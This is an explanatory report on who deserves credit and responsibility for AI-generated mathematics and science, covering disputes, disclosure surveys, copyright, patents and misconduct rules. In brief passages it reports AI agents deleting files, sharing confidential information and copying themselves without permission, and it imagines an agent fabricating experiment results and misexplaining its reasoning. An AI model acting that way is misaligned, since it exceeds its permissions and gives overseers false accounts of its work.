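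Bubeck gives a different account in the posts that TNW covers. He says that one of several options they discussed was for Buckmaster to be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. He remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for someone from Anthropic to be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own papers. Buckmaster also reports that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck has apologised for his choice of words but says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity. TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account.

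Even so, both accounts include an offer of authorship to someone who had not devised the proof and says he had not seen it. If Buckmaster had studied the proof and rewritten it clearly, he would have been an author of the new paper for much the same reason that Khanna and colleagues are authors of theirs. But Bubeck went much further in his first message to Alpöge, saying that "all the academic accolades" for the result would go to the pair. Rewriting a proof doesn't earn all the credit for finding it, and OpenAI could not transfer that credit by agreement.

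The treatment of Alpöge is also hard to justify by his contribution. Neither he nor Buckmaster had worked on OpenAI's proof, and both knew the subject well enough to help explain it. Bubeck's concern about giving a competitor's employee access to an internal model may have been a sensible commercial reason to keep Alpöge out of the project, but it isn't a reason to deny authorship to somebody who has done the work.

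A separate dispute concerns where the proof's ideas came from. Buckmaster says the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

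The Belgian researcher distinguishes three possibilities. OpenAI might have used confidential drafts, which would be a serious breach. It might have learned from the rumour that a neglected approach was promising, which would be unfair because OpenAI could put thousands of agents on that approach at once. Or its agents might have found a similar route independently, which would be legitimate. Public information isn't enough to establish which happened, and Buckmaster himself says he is not accusing OpenAI of using the pair's data. OpenAI says it gave its agents every version of the problem, with and without a force, which counts somewhat against the second possibility. But only the agents' logs and prompts could show what guided them.

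Lean can check a proof, but the mathematician Olga Holtz argues that checking "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*). If a model did learn an idea from someone's drafts, that person would be an uncredited contributor, and even the model's operators might not be able to identify them. Any researcher who signs a proof from a commercial model could be leaving out such a contributor, even if they report every prompt.

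### The Fields medallists' letter

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded with an open letter on 11 September. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The letter acknowledges that AI can solve major open problems but argues that AI companies may harm mathematics by using these problems as benchmarks.

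According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), 25 Fields medallists regard solving problems as a tool for gaining understanding and a rough measure of it. Mathematicians have valued solutions to famous problems largely because they usually brought new ideas. If companies produce true-or-false answers as fast as they can, solving problems may stop being a good measure of understanding. The medallists' letter also complains that companies have announced some solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new ideas and cite earlier work, which raises serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

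More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but some disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Nguyen points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. An AI's proof might likewise need a "village of mathematicians" to interpret it.

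That comparison supports sharing the work of understanding a proof. It is a weaker defence of publishing a proof that nobody has understood, because the mathematicians who wrote the parts of the classification could explain their own, like the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example. When a company releases an AI's proof and nobody can explain any part of it, mathematicians have to work out all of it for themselves.

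On 21 September, after the letter, a group of mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Aaronson says OpenAI released its 372 results in October on the Advisory Group's recommendation. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, replied that the Advisory Group had opened its first statement by saying companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all. Both accounts could be right, since a group can oppose such tests and still want a company to publish results it already has.

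### Does digesting a proof earn authorship?

Tao uses "digestion" to mean turning a correct proof into mathematics that people understand. Someone has to find the proof's main ideas, remove what is unnecessary, and connect it to what others already know. Traditionally, according to the medallists' letter, mathematicians present a result in talks, discuss it and keep simplifying it until graduate students, and perhaps undergraduates, can learn it from a textbook. For some ideas this has taken decades or even centuries.

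Digestion goes further than the checking in the standing example because it produces something other people can use. A researcher can check a proof and be able to defend it without making it easier for the next reader to follow.

There is a good case for rewarding a person who makes an AI-generated proof intelligible. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, not just getting answers, and that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, would redefine a mathematician as somebody who strives to understand how humans understand mathematics, and would change how mathematicians earn credit to match. If AI produces correct proofs faster than people can absorb them, explaining a proof may be more useful than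 producing another.

But being useful doesn't make someone the source of a proof. A textbook author digests hundreds of theorems and rightly gets credit for the book, but nobody thinks they discovered the theorems, because readers don't expect new results in a textbook. Readers do expect them in a research paper, so they will credit its authors with the theorem unless they read otherwise in the paper.

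Digestion can also lead to new mathematics. *Flows in High Degree Places* replaced a subroutine and simplified the decomposition, so those parts of the final argument originated with Khanna and colleagues. A shorter proof of a known theorem can be publishable on its own, and its author gets credit for the new proof but not for proving the theorem first. The same convention would work when the first proof came from an AI. We could credit Khanna and colleagues with authorship of the paper and of whatever they simplified, and credit Astra with finding the main ideas.

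| Case | Source of the main ideas | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | 6.2 Astra | Verified, simplified and clarified the argument |
| *Flows in High Degree Places* | Claude Opus 5.5, for the first versions of the results | Simplified both results, verified them and wrote the manuscript |
| *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* | The author, a colleague and GPT-6 Astra, for different parts | Posed the problem, suggested an approach and traced who had which idea |
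| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Internal agents, by OpenAI's account | Chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed on insights |
| Buckmaster's rewrite (offered, declined) | The same agents | Would have explained the proof |

One could object that this gives people too much credit, because AI can also help with digestion. If a model finds a proof, simplifies it and writes a clear introduction, a person who signs the paper hasn't digested the proof, though they may have learned it from the model's text. They are in the same position as the researcher who checked the proof. Digestion therefore makes people authors only if they do it themselves, and a clearly written paper is no longer good evidence that its listed authors did.

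### How often mathematicians report using AI

Readers can only tell these cases apart if authors report what the AI did. To find out how many do, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie opened all 152 new papers in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory sections from 14 to 18 September 2026. The papers had about 300 authors in total. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he sorted the papers by what their authors reported.

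| What the paper stated about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors did not use it | 6 | 3.9% |
| They used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| They used it for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

The two fields gave almost the same results. De Bie thinks that 34.9% probably underestimates the real share of papers that used AI for the mathematics, but the survey can't show by how much. The real share would be 34.9% if none of the authors who made no statement about AI had used it this way, and 91% if all of them had. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics in 79% of the 67 papers that included a statement. People who used AI heavily may have been more likely to include one, so that figure can't be applied to the other papers.

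These papers came from a single week, right after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and "use for the mathematics" covers anything from testing an idea to proving the main theorem. The survey does establish that readers can infer very little from the lack of a statement, since the paper might be entirely human work or its main theorem might have come from a model.

De Bie also emailed all these papers' authors to ask for a statement or suggest improvements to the one they had. De Bie had received 33 replies at the time of writing, some of them generated by AI. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, while others refused to name the model they had used. One said AI had found a connection they hadn't noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. It would be odd to say that author had no part in the idea, since both works were theirs.

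De Bie recommends that every paper include a statement about AI use, even if only to say that the authors didn't use it. Authors who used AI for mathematics should name the models, the theorems or sections concerned, and whether the AI was exploring, proving or reviewing. A term like "proofreading" is too vague, since it could mean correcting the English or looking for mistakes in the argument. Authors should also disclose money or early access from AI companies. According to De Bie, Springer told one journal's editorial board that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026, which would bring mathematics closer to the rules that many medical publishers already have.

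### Disclosure or a methods section?

The computer scientist William Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. His main evidence in *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) comes from helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot, but one of the others got positive scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages, although its later proofs had no substance.

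The people who submitted one paper admitted that they had never read it. A language model had generated the whole paper, and they were testing whether it could get past human referees. They planned to use the referees' comments to train their system. The researcher in the approving version of the standing example at least reads the draft once.

SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer found the policy too vague to be useful, and authors who broke it were rarely penalized. The lack of penalties is a problem for the proposal too, because authors willing to submit a paper they haven't read may also be willing to lie about it. More detailed rules would mostly help honest authors, few of whom had disclosed enough to be informative. Kretschmer accepts that disclosure won't solve everything but considers it a necessary part of the solution.

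Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, thinks disclosure covers the wrong information. Saying that a model proved three of a paper's lemmas assigns credit but doesn't describe a method. Mathematicians traditionally didn't need a methods section because they all worked in roughly the same way, by reading, thinking and talking at a whiteboard. An author who operates a model is using a new method and should describe it the way other scientists describe their instruments.

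Huiberts suggests that authors publish the raw transcripts and report which models they tried, how often each found the key ideas, what the work cost, which hints they gave, where the ideas came from and what the model got wrong. By this standard, a statement that followed all of De Bie's advice could still give too little detail. De Bie's kind of statement shows readers which parts the authors may not have originated, while Huiberts's kind of report would show whether the authors' hints made any difference to those parts.

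Transcripts would help most with small projects. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages on it, which would take a month to read at one per second without a break. For work on that scale, readers would need the human prompts separately, along with a record of when people intervened.

Any such requirement must also specify which uses are important enough to report. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A" (Idrissi, 2026). This is sensible as a rule about what mathematicians may do, especially since Idrissi asks other models to attack a promising argument and then reads it critically himself. But the difference matters more for credit, because people usually cite a paper for its main theorem. An author who leaves that theorem to a model therefore has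 more to disclose than one who leaves a routine lemma to it.

One simple way to measure an author's contribution might be to subtract whatever an AI can produce when given only the problem. If nine out of ten sessions find the key idea without hints, the author's prompts probably added little. But the test has to happen before publication. Huiberts points out that some of these questions become unanswerable once a paper is public, because models can then absorb it.

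Subtracting what a model can do is a poor way to define authorship, though. Suppose a mathematician devises a proof unaided in 2026, and a new model finds the same proof from the problem statement alone in 2027. By that definition, the mathematician would have contributed nothing to the proof.

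## If no person wrote the paper, did the AI write it, or did nobody?

If "wrote" means producing the words and the findings, the AI wrote the paper. The main argument against listing an AI as an author is that it can't take responsibility for a paper, but it can still have written one. "Author" often means more than "writer", though, and a work can have no author in that fuller sense. The US Copyright Office already takes the view that works people obtain by prompting alone have no author in that sense.

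### The case for naming the AI

The main reason to name an AI is accuracy. Readers who see one person's name on a paper usually assume the ideas came from that person, and leaving out the agent that produced them encourages this mistake.

In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines writing a paper by email with a student who does half the work. The student turns out to have been mostly feeding the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the by-line, but that it would feel strange to publish as the only author. It would feel strange because half the work came from elsewhere, and removing the student doesn't make that half Fortnow's.

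Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026), in *Project Rachel*, compare unacknowledged AI work to ghost authorship. They call the two ethical violations identical because both mislead readers about where ideas came from. Both do mislead readers, but leaving a colleague off a by-line also cheats a contributor, who can lose a promotion over it. That second complaint doesn't apply to an AI, because it can't lose a promotion.

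Levy points out that AI systems already do work that would sometimes earn a person co-authorship, such as thinking of objections to an argument and replying to them. He argues that if journals awarded authorship for a substantial intellectual contribution alone, they might have to accept that AIs already qualify.

A by-line can be accurate without naming everything a paper depends on. Fortnow would not list the mathematicians whose work went into a model's training data, because researchers cite the work they rely on rather than adding its authors as co-authors. Fortnow also thinks that someone who solves a problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, need not list the company that made it, because the model is then a tool. This is hard to reconcile with the story about the student, whose ChatGPT was presumably a released model too. If it was only a tool, sole authorship should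 have felt natural.

### The case against

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) make a detailed case against AI authors in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*. They begin with an imagined scientist who gave an agent a project two weeks ago. The agent has collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it.

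Resnik and colleagues distinguish causal agency, the capacity to make things happen, from moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it. The parent may be, because the parent is a moral agent who had a duty to supervise the child and helped cause the accident by failing to do so. On this account, people are responsible for something only if they are moral agents, had a relevant duty and helped cause it.

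According to Resnik and colleagues, AI research agents clearly have causal agency but lack moral agency. Making a moral choice requires understanding one's duty and being motivated from within to do it. They think this depends on properties that include a body, consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt, and they see too little evidence that current agents have them.

They conclude that an AI can't meet two requirements of authorship. If readers suspect that data are fabricated, an author must answer for the data, and only a moral agent can do that. Authors must also consent to publication, and valid consent requires the ability to make an informed choice based on one's own values. Resnik and colleagues reject the term "AI scientist" for a similar reason. They think scientific communities depend on members who share certain values and agree to live by them.

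They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about moral agency and that some would grant current AI systems a degree of it. But the case against AI authors doesn't need the claims about bodies and consciousness. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so a journal can't sanction it. The company that runs it may also have withdrawn the model by the time a reader finds an error. Even Monperrus and colleagues, who want publishers to accept AI authorship, agree that AI systems can't bear professional consequences.

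### Must every author be responsible?

Levy argues that many human co-authors would also fail a strict test of responsibility. Dropping the requirement would allow AIs to count as authors. Holding authors responsible only for their own contributions would exclude AIs but keep nearly everyone who now counts as an author. Holding each author responsible for the whole paper would also move many people into a lesser category that he calls "authorship-lite".

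Resnik and colleagues reply that somebody must be responsible when data can't be reproduced or an analysis is flawed, particularly if regulators have approved a medical product based on that work. This is a good reason for every paper to have a responsible author, but a by-line could still name an agent alongside a person who answers for everything the agent did. A better reason for excluding the agent is that readers expect to be able to question anyone named on a by-line, and would have to find out which names were exceptions if agents were listed.

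The review also considers papers for which no person qualifies as an author, as in the approving version of the standing example. Resnik and colleagues would have people contribute more from the beginning instead of naming the agent as an author. If it is too late for that, a person might still contribute by auditing the data, repeating an experiment or proposing another interpretation, though the review considers this less than ideal. The approving researcher could become an author this way, but only of a revised paper, and it would still be unclear who wrote the one the agent had already finished.

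Some people argue that authorship rules should stop depending on who produced a text, because nobody can reliably tell human writing from AI writing. Resnik and colleagues answer that nobody could ever tell a paid technical writer's prose from a clinical investigator's, and that this didn't make ghost authorship acceptable. They also don't rule out that AI systems will become moral agents one day. That possibility doesn't justify treating AI systems as authors now, just as we don't let eight-year-olds vote even though they will probably be adults in ten years.

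### Three duties for human authors

Resnik and colleagues give three duties to scientists who use AI research agents:

1. Oversee and manage the agent. Scientists should stay fully engaged throughout the research and treat the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoc, who will make mistakes and need criticism.
2. Disclose what the agent contributed. The paper should specify what the agent did, such as designing or running experiments, and give technical details including the model and version. The information should be prominent and free of needless jargon.
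3. Be accountable after publication. Scientists should answer questions from colleagues and the public, share data and code, correct the paper if necessary, and respond to any allegations of misconduct.

Close supervision takes up some of the time an agent saves. Resnik and colleagues accept this loss because agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and copied themselves without permission. They think some work, such as carbon dating and molecular screening, may eventually become highly automated, but that it is too early to relax supervision.

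In the running example, the approving researcher fails the duty of oversight. The checking researcher does better but starts late. Resnik and colleagues want people involved at the crucial decision points, and the agent had already passed all of them. The directing researcher comes closest to what they describe. But someone could fulfil all three duties while contributing few of the ideas and none of the sentences, so fulfilling them doesn't make a person the paper's writer.

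### Does the argument show that the AI didn't write the paper?

The argument from responsibility is about who belongs on a by-line, and it doesn't settle who wrote the paper. In the plate example, the child isn't responsible for breaking the plate but did break it, and nobody would say that the parent broke it instead. Likewise, an agent could have written a paper that only a person can be responsible for.

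Resnik and colleagues agree that agents can develop hypotheses, run experiments and write reports, and they want papers to disclose when agents have done so. They object only to calling such an agent an author or a scientist.

One of the three, Robert Pennock, had already separated writing from authorship in American Scientist (2024). He argued that scientific authorship is less about writing a text than authorizing it as a fair report of the evidence. In his view, signing a paper is like endorsing a cheque, because scientists who sign are telling readers that they have checked the data and calculations and will stand by them. He would list an AI as a tool, as film credits might list Panavision equipment.

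By this definition, the checking researcher is an author, while the approving researcher has endorsed the paper without checking what it says. But being an author in this sense doesn't make the checking researcher the writer. Pennock doesn't claim that it does, and says that a paper produced with little more than a clever prompt "isn't original work".

Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett argue in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that a computer can't be an author because it isn't a person trying to connect with other people. If writing is a kind of communication, a text that nobody meant might not count as writing, in which case the AI didn't write the paper. This seems too strict, because someone can learn a theorem from an agent's proof, and sensibly ask where it came from, whether or not anybody meant it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that nobody wrote the paper,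 not that the listed author did.

"Wrote it" can mean four things. The agent in the standing example clearly chose the words, and it originated most of the ideas. People dispute whether it understands the paper, and it can't take responsibility for it.

### Rachel So

Agents4Science required AI authors, but it was a conference set up for that purpose. Monperrus and colleagues wanted to see how the rest of the academic world would respond to an AI author. They invented a researcher called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and created a Google Scholar profile for her. Between March and October 2025, more than ten papers appeared under her name. They were about AI and academic publishing, a field where the team thought errors would do little harm. The team generated them first with a system for summarising scientific literature and later with an agent based on Claude 4.5.

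Publishers' rules against AI authors made it impossible to publish the papers in a journal, so the team put them on an ordinary web server for Google Scholar to find. On 16 August, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a paper, and the team declined. The first documented citation appeared ten days later, in a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden.

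This is weak evidence that academics will accept AI authors, because the people involved probably didn't know Rachel So was one. A note in each paper described Rachel So as "an AI scientist", but the Google Scholar profile did not make this obvious. Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably didn't realise, and they chose not to tell the journal's editor. They had considered a more explicit name, such as "Rachel AI-Generated", but thought the stigma of AI would reduce the papers' impact.

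The project does show that naming an AI on the by-line may not help readers learn where the work came from, even though that is the reason for naming it. A reader who sees "Rachel So" in a list of references will assume that a person wrote the paper. That is arguably worse than naming only the operator, who is a real person.

Monperrus and colleagues did not list an AI as an author of their own report on the project. They say in the acknowledgements that Claude 4.5 drafted some of the text, and that the three of them reviewed everything and take full responsibility.

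### The physics paper and Kevin Weil

In February 2026, Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, became an author of a physics paper, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026). The by-line lists him as "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI", so he represents the company, and the model is not an author. Middleton and colleagues reported instead that he was included "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which would have made him something like a proxy for the model.

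The paper is about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a certain way. They had often presumed that one type of gluon amplitude was always zero, but the paper shows that it is nonzero under special conditions.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains how the physicists and the AI models divided the work. The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal model then spent about 12 hours finding the same formula and proving it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicists took a week to go through the solution, check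 the calculations by hand and turn it all into a paper. One of them, Andrew Strominger, had picked the problem because it had resisted concerted efforts but was understood well enough to explain clearly to an AI.

People therefore contributed much more here than in the approving version of the standing example. They had the question, suspected that the usual assumption was wrong and worked out the cases the model generalised from. But they did not find the general formula, the paper's key result. Strominger recalled a moment when it "felt like I was working with a creative person", though he added that this was all psychological.

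The paper credits GPT-5.2 Pro with conjecturing the formula and the internal model with proving it. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, still complains that the paper makes it hard to judge the AI's contribution, and that OpenAI's press release and one author's posts on X contain more detail. If so, the by-line was not the main problem, since adding GPT-5.2 to it would still not have told readers who worked out the four cases, from three gluons to six, on which the model based its formula.

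One advantage of naming a company instead of a model is that a company can answer questions and appoint somebody to deal with them. OpenAI was also the only listed author of its May 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem. Fortnow approves, comparing this to a Higgs boson paper credited to the "ATLAS Collaboration", with its nearly three thousand members listed at the end. But he says that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should also list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding author. That would avoid the problem with the Navier–Stokes proof, where OpenAI's by-line doesn't show who did what.

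### Identifiers for AI authors

In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose a way to mark AI authors as AI. Researchers can already register for an ORCID, a permanent number that links them to their publications and distinguishes them from others with the same name. AICID, short for AI Contributor Identifier, would do the same for AI systems. Each record would give the model's name and version, the date the record was created and the system's operator. The operator would have to log in with their own ORCID, so that anyone who found fabricated data in a paper could trace who was responsible. Vidal and Monperrus have built an early prototype.

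They take no position on whether AIs should be authors, but argue that journals need a reliable identifier to enforce either policy. A journal that banned AI authors could reject submissions that declared an AICID, while one that accepted them could make it compulsory. Rejecting those submissions would give people a reason not to declare one, and someone who wants to publish an agent's paper under their own name can choose not to register the agent.

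Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, although they oppose AI authors. They compare it to the serial number on an electron microscope. If papers produced with one agent kept containing the same type of error, other researchers could use the number to find all the papers produced with that agent. But companies keep updating their models, so it isn't obvious when an agent has become a different one. Vidal and Monperrus let the operator decide, which would make such searches less reliable because two operators could treat the same update differently.

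An identifier could correct the main fault of Project Rachel by showing in databases that Rachel So is not a person. It would not give the AI any responsibility, since every complaint would go to the human operator.

### Works with no legal author

Copyright law allows a third answer, that a work may have no author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that Thaler named the machine as the picture's sole author and himself only as the copyright owner. The Office refused because no human had created the picture.

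A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, on 2 March 2026. Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports that the Court gave no reasons. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court could still consider the human-author requirement in a later case.

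Thaler didn't claim to have created the picture, but people who write careful prompts often claim some creative role. The U.S. Copyright Office considered such claims in a report in January 2025. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarises the office's conclusion that copyright can protect AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, for example by arranging or modifying it creatively, and that providing prompts alone is not enough.

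The report illustrates this with an AI-generated picture of a cat. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture followed the prompt but also included much that the prompt had not specified, such as the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that prompts don't give users enough control over the result, and that revising them repeatedly doesn't change this. But it limited this conclusion to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so it might decide differently about a tool that gave users much finer control.

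A court may soon rule on the Office's view. Jason Allen is suing over the Office's refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney. The work won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argue that the image Midjourney generated can't be copyrighted and that Allen revised it only modestly. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided in July.

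If the Office is right, the agent's draft in the standing example has no legal author in any of the three versions. A request for a paper leaves even more unspecified than a request for a cat. The directing researcher chooses the question and corrects the agent's course, but this would not determine how the sentences express the findings. A researcher who rewrote parts of the draft could have copyright in those parts.

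The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, by contrast, provided that when a computer generates a work with no human author, whoever made the necessary arrangements legally counts as its author. Under this rule, even the approving researcher might be the legal author of the whole draft, because they set up the agent and paid for it. Since the researcher would have done the same work in both countries, the laws must be settling who, if anyone, should have rights over the draft rather than who wrote it.

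### Who conceived the invention?

Patent law has a separate test. In the United States, only people can be inventors, and only if they conceived the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that conception requires a specific and settled solution to a problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The inventor must have the invention so clearly in mind that a person of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research.

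The guidance replaced a 2024 version that applied a test for joint inventors to people who worked with AI. The Office now considers this a mistake, because an AI isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, and adds that inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help. If one person worked with an AI, the Office asks only whether that person conceived the invention.

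Suppose one of the agent's 40 experiments in the standing example produced a patentable method. The approving researcher had at most a general goal, so they didn't conceive the method. The directing researcher had a question, which is closer to a research plan than to a solution, so they conceived the method only if they supplied the solution in one of their corrections. The checking researcher is a harder case, because after weeks of study they may have a complete idea of the method in mind, but they got it from the agent. The guidance doesn't directly address this situation, although under it the inventor of a new plant must have helped to create the plant as well as appreciated that it was unique.

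If no person conceived the method, it has no inventor under US law. But the Patent Office may never find out, because it generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. It also refuses priority claims based on a foreign application that names an AI as the only inventor. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI, the US application must name only the person.

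### Why legal and scientific authorship can differ

| Version | Author under ICMJE's criteria? | Author of the agent's draft in US copyright law? | Inventor of a method the agent found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | No | No | No |
| Checking | Unclear | No, except for parts they rewrote | Doubtful |
| Directing | Yes | No, except for parts they rewrote | Only if they supplied the solution |

The answers differ because the rules have different purposes. Copyright gives control over how a text expresses its ideas, but not over the ideas and facts themselves, which are most of what a research paper contributes. A scientist who designed a study and had a colleague draft the paper could be an author under ICMJE's rules without having written any protected expression. Someone hired to write up the results would have written protected expression without being an author under those rules. Patents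 reward whoever conceived an invention, so a researcher who only collected the data might be an author of the paper but not an inventor.

Legal authorship can also belong to an organisation that did none of the work. Resnik and colleagues note that a US company can be the copyright author of a work it hired people to create. If scientific credit followed the same rule, many by-lines would name an employer instead of the researchers.

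Resnik and colleagues don't think a change in the law would settle whether an AI can be an author. Companies have had legal rights in the United States for more than 130 years and still can't be inventors, so AI systems might become legal persons without becoming inventors or authors. Even if the law did recognise AI authors, they argue, the practice could still be unethical. A court ruling that denied copyright to an agent's draft also wouldn't show that the findings were false, or that no person needed to answer for them.

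## Who answers when an agent-written paper is wrong?

The listed author answers for the error, even if an AI research agent made it. At a minimum, this means explaining what went wrong and correcting the paper. Whether the author also deserves punishment depends on what they knew about the risk and how much they checked. Journals decide on retractions separately from universities' decisions on misconduct, so a journal can retract a paper even if its author committed no misconduct.

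### From a reader's email to a penalty

Suppose the agent in the standing example skipped one of its 40 experiments and made up the results. A reader repeats the experiment, gets very different numbers and emails the researcher, who is the only person to ask.

In the checking and directing versions, the researcher knows the agent's files and could soon discover that this experiment produced no output. They could have missed the problem earlier because they had rerun only the key results. The approving researcher would first have to work out what the experiment was for. They could ask the agent, but Mo (2026) warns in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached a result.

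A dissatisfied reader can complain to the journal. COPE advises editors to ask the author for an explanation and the raw data, and to contact the author's university if the answer is unsatisfactory. The editor can correct the paper if the error affects only a small part of it, or retract it if the findings are unreliable. COPE treats retraction as a way of correcting the literature rather than a punishment, so an editor can retract a paper without establishing who was at fault.

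One invented experiment also casts doubt on the other 39. The researcher who checked results can show the editor the ones they reran, so the editor might correct the paper instead of retracting it. The researcher who only approved the paper has nothing to show, so the editor would have good reason to retract it. In a similar case, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* after the journal's editors could not explain how the fake references got there.

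The researcher's university may also investigate. If the US Public Health Service funded the work, the university must follow rules from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which apply to allegations received since 1 January 2026. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) gives a university 90 days for an initial inquiry and 180 days for a full investigation, though either can take longer if the university justifies the delay. The university can clear an honest author at the inquiry, because HHS dropped a proposal that would have reserved findings of honest error for the investigation. It can also warn journals about doubtful data before it finishes. If the university finds misconduct, HHS can impose its own penalties, and a separate official can bar the researcher from federal funding.

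Errors often take years to lead to a retraction. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Another Sydney investigation of astrophysicist leads to retraction* (2026) covered the retraction of a 2014 paper after the University of Sydney concluded that several figures were "likely fabricated". Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) describes how a 2019 economics paper was retracted that December because images supposedly produced in the mid-20th century contained modern text. Neither case involved an agent, but twelve years after an agent-written paper came out, the company would probably have withdrawn the model, and the researcher might have deleted the agent's files.

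### Could signing the paper be reckless?

Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard explain in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* that US rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research or in reporting its results. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. To find misconduct, a university must also show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice in the field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly rather than through honest error.

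The approving researcher didn't set out to publish invented data and didn't know that the paper contained any, so the only remaining possibility is recklessness. Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary, quotes the new definition, under which researchers are reckless if they report results "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* says the wording is consistent with an administrative law judge's 2018 decision in ORI v. Kreipke. ORI is the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases for HHS.

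Indifference to a *risk* of fabrication makes most sense when somebody or something else might be doing the fabricating, so a researcher may not be able to use the defence that the agent made up the data. Crowell & Moring suggest that the definition could make supervisors more accountable, and a person who hands 40 experiments to an agent is in a similar position. The question appears to be untested in the US.

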